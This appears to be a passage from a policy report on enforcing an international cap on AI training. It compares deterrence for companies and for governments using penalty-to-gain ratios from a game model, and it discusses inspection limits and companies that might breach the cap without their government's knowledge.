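
The 32% figure applies to governments with Gan's assumed payoffs, not to companies. In the reporting example, a 2.2% chance of detection was enough to make a developer comply, because the $900 million fine was 45 times the cost of complying. In Gan's game, a country that cheats on the agreement gains 0.7 units if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so the penalty is only about twice the gain.

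A government can raise the penalty for a company by passing a law, but no court can impose a comparable fine on the United States or China. In the game, a state can be punished only by its rival resuming the race, which also hurts the rival. This punishment has to come before the window closes, whereas a court can fine a company years after the violation.

States are also harder to inspect than companies. A regulator can order a company to hand over its records and punish it for refusing, but a state can turn inspectors away or close its airspace, and it may help its own companies hide a training run. A rival state might treat the refusal as a violation, but only if the agreement clearly defines it as one or the rival is willing to risk ending the agreement over a suspicion.

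An international cap would need to deter both governments and companies, because governments sign agreements but companies do most of the training. A company might break the cap without its government's knowledge, and the other country could mistake this for cheating by the government. Each government would therefore have to catch its own companies quickly and share the evidence. Domestic penalties would also have to be much larger than those in today's reporting laws, because a cap prohibits training above a limit rather than just requiring companies to report it.
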